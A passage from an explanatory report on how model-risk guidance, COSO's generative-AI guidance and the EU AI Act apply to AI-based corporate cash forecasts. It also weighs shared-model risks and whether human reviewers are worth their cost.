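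The definition of a model leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and the guidance also excludes generative AI (such as chatbots) and AI agents. Even at a very large bank, the guidance would therefore cover a statistical model that predicts late payments, but not a spreadsheet that adds up invoices or a forecast from ChatGPT. The supervisors still expect banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

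In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). They apply to British banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The principles have been in force since May 2024, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says they have "enforcement bite". The PRA amended the document in April 2026 but classed the changes as low-impact.

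The British principles cover AI more broadly than the American guidance does. The PRA's slides for a meeting with banks, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe the principles as covering all types of model. How they apply in practice is less settled. The PRA (2025) discussed this with 21 firms that October, and members of the Bank of England's consortium were still discussing it in February 2026.

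Neither country's guidance applies to manufacturers or retailers, but it may affect them indirectly, because a bank may run a company's accounts through a model when deciding whether to lend. A company can also adopt the parts that are useful to it.

### COSO's guidance on internal control

COSO, a private American committee sponsored by accounting and auditing associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control, the checks that keep a company's operations and reports reliable. On 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, it released *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, which applies the framework's 17 principles to eight types of generative AI use and gives minimum expectations for controls. One of these types is "insight generation", which could include asking a language model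 to forecast cash or explain a change in the forecast.

KPMG (2026) distinguishes COSO's frameworks, which go through a formal process and set authoritative expectations, from guidance like this, which helps companies apply them. No company has to follow the guidance. However, companies listed in the United States have to assess their controls over financial reporting, and because most use COSO's framework to do it, their auditors may well consult the guidance.

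An internal cash forecast usually falls outside those assessments because it never enters the published accounts. It falls within them when accountants use it to decide whether a factory is still worth its recorded value, or whether the company can keep trading for another year. The same model may then need much stronger supporting evidence.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that supply AI systems the Act classes as high-risk to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

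The European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) does not list a company's forecast of its own cash as a high-risk use. The nearest entry covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies. A lender that used an AI forecast of a freelancer's cash flow to judge her credit could therefore come under these rules, but the freelancer would not if she used the same forecast to plan her tax payments.

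The EU has postponed the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected.

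One provision, Article 4, does apply to ordinary companies. It requires any organisation that uses AI in its work to take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy". The duty has applied since February 2025, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) softened it in July 2026, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A European company with an AI cash model might comply by teaching its finance team how the model works and where it tends to fail. A forecast that repeats last year's figure probably does not count as AI.

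| Rule | Whom it binds | Current dates | Does it reach an ordinary company's cash forecast? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IESBA code | Members of accountancy bodies that adopt it | Technology provisions since 15 December 2024, with national variations | Yes, through any accountant who uses the forecast |
| US model-risk guidance | Nobody strictly; written mainly for banks above $30 billion | Since 17 April 2026 | No |
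| UK model-risk principles | Banks and similar firms with approved capital models | Since May 2024, amended April 2026 | No |
| COSO guidance on generative AI | Nobody directly | Since 23 February 2026 | Only by choice, or when the forecast supports the published accounts |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers of high-risk AI | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses | No |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Organisations that supply or use AI | Since February 2025, softened July 2026 | Yes, but only as a duty to support staff training |

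### When many companies use the same model

A company can control its own model and still suffer from an error that other companies' models share. The Bank of England warned in its 2025 report *Financial Stability in Focus* that common weaknesses in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit.

The Bank of England's concerns about AI shifted during 2026. In April, its Financial Policy Committee judged that financial firms had not yet deployed generative AI or agents in ways that would threaten the whole system, a view the Bank passed on to Parliament's Treasury Committee. In July, the Financial Policy Committee was concerned about cyberattacks, operational failures and the share prices of AI firms, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. By November it was examining what happens when many AI agents respond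 to similar information, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports its warning that these agents could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity.

These statements concern the financial system, but the same reasoning applies to corporate cash. Suppose that 200 companies use one bank, and each has a 5% chance in a given week of needing an emergency loan of 1 million because its forecast was wrong. If the forecasts fail independently, the bank lends about 10 million in an average week and very rarely more than 20 million. If all the companies use one vendor's model and it fails for all of them at once, the average is still 10 million, but in one week out of 20 they request 200 million. Each company's backtest would look the same in both cases. A treasurer who relies on a credit line to cover a bad forecast should therefore ask whether the lender's other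 customers are likely to need theirs in the same week.

### Whether a human reviewer is worth the cost

Many of these rules and controls rely on a person to review the model's output. Critics object that the reviewer often lacks both the time and the information to disagree with it. The company then pays for a review that does not change its decisions, but it can blame the reviewer when one goes wrong.

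Suppose a review costs 1,000 a month and there is a 2% chance each month of a forecasting error that would cost 200,000. The expected loss is 4,000 a month, so the review must prevent at least a quarter of that loss to cover its cost. The people Beck and colleagues tested caught less than a third of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, and a busy manager who signs 50 forecasts in an afternoon could easily catch less than a quarter of the errors that matter.

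Compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act is hard to test because it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers have recognised their own automation bias, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act makes the supplier responsible for making people aware of automation bias, although much of the bias comes from the setting in which people work. A supplier can add warnings to its software but cannot control how much time a treasurer has before a board meeting.

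Defenders of human review can answer that the better rules require more than a signature. A reviewer without expertise, independence or standing would fail the American supervisors' test of effective challenge, and Article 14 calls for people who can override the system or stop it. Some reviewers also have information that the model lacks, as the experiments with Credit2B's suppliers and the spare-parts shops suggest.

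The objection is right about reviewers who only sign, and a company can use a sample of independent forecasts to find out whether it has any. A reviewer who regularly had better information but let the model's figure stand needs more time or more authority. If she never had anything to add, the company should drop the review and spend the money on data checks.

There is much less evidence that controls reduce losses than that they reduce errors. Blanc and Setzer's statistical correction and Goodwin's requirement for written reasons both reduced forecast errors, but neither study measured the financial effect. The spare-parts experiment did measure profit, and its results favoured giving people more freedom. The American supervisors' guidance contains no estimate of the losses it prevents.

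A gain in average accuracy may save a company little money. The three-unit company's six-week forecast has a typical error of 0.7 million, so to keep the chance of breaching its loan terms at 10%, it has to plan for a balance about 0.9 million above the minimum. Reducing the error by 8%, the median reduction from Blanc and Setzer's correction, would let it hold 0.07 million less, which saves under 6,000 a year if it borrows at 8%. An expensive validation therefore has to pay for itself by preventing rare, large mistakes, such as signing a lease based on a forecast that is missing four weeks of invoices. Because such mistakes are rare, a single company could run its controls for a decade without learning whether they work. A group with 100 subsidiaries could find out sooner by introducing a control at a randomly chosen half of them and comparing emergency borrowing and loan breaches between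 the two halves over the next few years.
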